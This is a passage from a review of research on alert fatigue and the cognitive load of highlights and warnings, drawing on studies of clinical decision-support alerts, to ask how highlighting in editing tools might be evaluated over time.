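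Objective measures have given only indirect evidence about whether marks and alerts add to cognitive load. Dixon and colleagues found that people controlled a joystick less well when an aid gave frequent false alarms, which is evidence that an unreliable aid takes attention from other work. This evidence is indirect because the aid spoke aloud and the second task needed constant control. Khojah and colleagues' eye tracking of labelled code suggests that time spent looking is not a simple measure of mental effort.

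Zhang, Yang and Li (2025), in *Attentional Selection and Allocation to Alarm Signals in Complex Environments*, recruited 120 people for two experiments in which they recorded brain activity. A simulated alarm flashed ten shapes around the edge of the screen for a tenth of a second, and participants had to find the odd one out and report which way it faced. A separate task appeared in the centre. About a quarter of a second after the shapes appeared, the recordings showed a signal that researchers associate with holding attention on a target. The strength of this signal was related to how people rated their workload afterwards. When the central task came first, the difficulty of that task changed the relationship.

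An experiment of this kind could show whether a shaded word holds a reader's attention after they have decided it is correct, which no questionnaire could. But the link is a correlation across people, and flashing shapes are far more intrusive than shading. A simpler test would give readers of highlighted and plain output the same second task, such as responding to an occasional tone, and compare their response times.

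### Repeated use and alert fatigue

The sessions in the programming and scriptwriting experiments lasted about an hour. Sarti and colleagues followed translators through a main task spread over two weeks. Some of those translators ended up disregarding the highlights, as did some of the people who corrected transcripts. For effects over months or years, we have to look at other kinds of warning.

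The most useful evidence comes from hospitals and clinics, where software warns doctors about problems such as drug interactions. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many people blame *alert fatigue*, a term that covers two explanations. One is overload, in which people receive too much information to sort the useful alerts from the useless ones, and the remedy is to show fewer alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which people see an alert so often that it loses its effect, and the remedy is to replace old alerts or change how they look.

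Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. The data covered 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%, too low to show clear patterns.

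For reminders, the records fit the overload explanation better:

- With each additional reminder per visit, a clinician's likelihood of accepting reminders fell by 30%. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 per visit accepted 16%, and the others accepted 27%.
- About a quarter of reminders repeated an earlier one to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year. Each increase of five percentage points in this share went with a 10% fall in acceptance.
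- If a clinician had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats. If they had accepted it the first time, they overrode 52%.
- The number of patients and visits made no difference, so busyness in itself does not seem to be the cause.

Desensitisation would show up as a high acceptance rate for a new reminder followed by a decline. Only one of six new reminders showed this pattern. It was for flu vaccination, and the researchers think acceptance fell because patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence on overload is also mixed. The review that gave the range of 49 to 96% found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and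 the share overridden.

The study compared clinicians with one another, so it doesn't show that the same clinician accepts fewer reminders when the number rises. The researchers also couldn't tell which overrides were mistakes, since a doctor who dismisses a reminder for the third time may have had a good reason all along. They didn't measure mental effort directly and inferred overload from the number and kind of alerts.

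Highlights can repeat, as alerts do. A writing tool might shade the same correct surname every time the user opens the document, making them repeat a decision they have already made. A tool that remembered dismissed highlights would remove these repeats without changing the detector or its threshold. Pruning might bring only a limited improvement, however. In one study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists still overrode 86% of alerts after a hospital retired irrelevant ones, down from 93%.

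Reviews of other medical software describe similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from devices that patients wear. Effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Frequent false alarms added to staff workload and led some staff to ignore alarms or switch them off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than ten. The nurses rated their own vigilance, and only once, so the study can't establish that the alerts caused these differences. The same review lists three remedies: ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding serious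 ones, and using software that learns which alerts each person dismisses. Each has worked in practice only in single-site studies.

Direct measurements of mental effort are scarce here as well. In *Workload and workflow implications*, a review of decision-support tools in general practice, ten articles mention alert fatigue but only three refer to cognitive workload. Readers might also report little fatigue because they have stopped relying on the highlights. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that the alerts in their hospital's system were not effective, so staff didn't rely on them and there was "no fatigue involved".

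A long trial of highlighting would therefore need to track workload scores, how many highlights people open, and how many highlighted errors they correct. A falling workload score is an improvement if people open fewer highlights each month but still correct as many of the highlighted errors, because they have learned which ones to skip. If they also correct fewer errors, the score has fallen because they have stopped checking the highlights.
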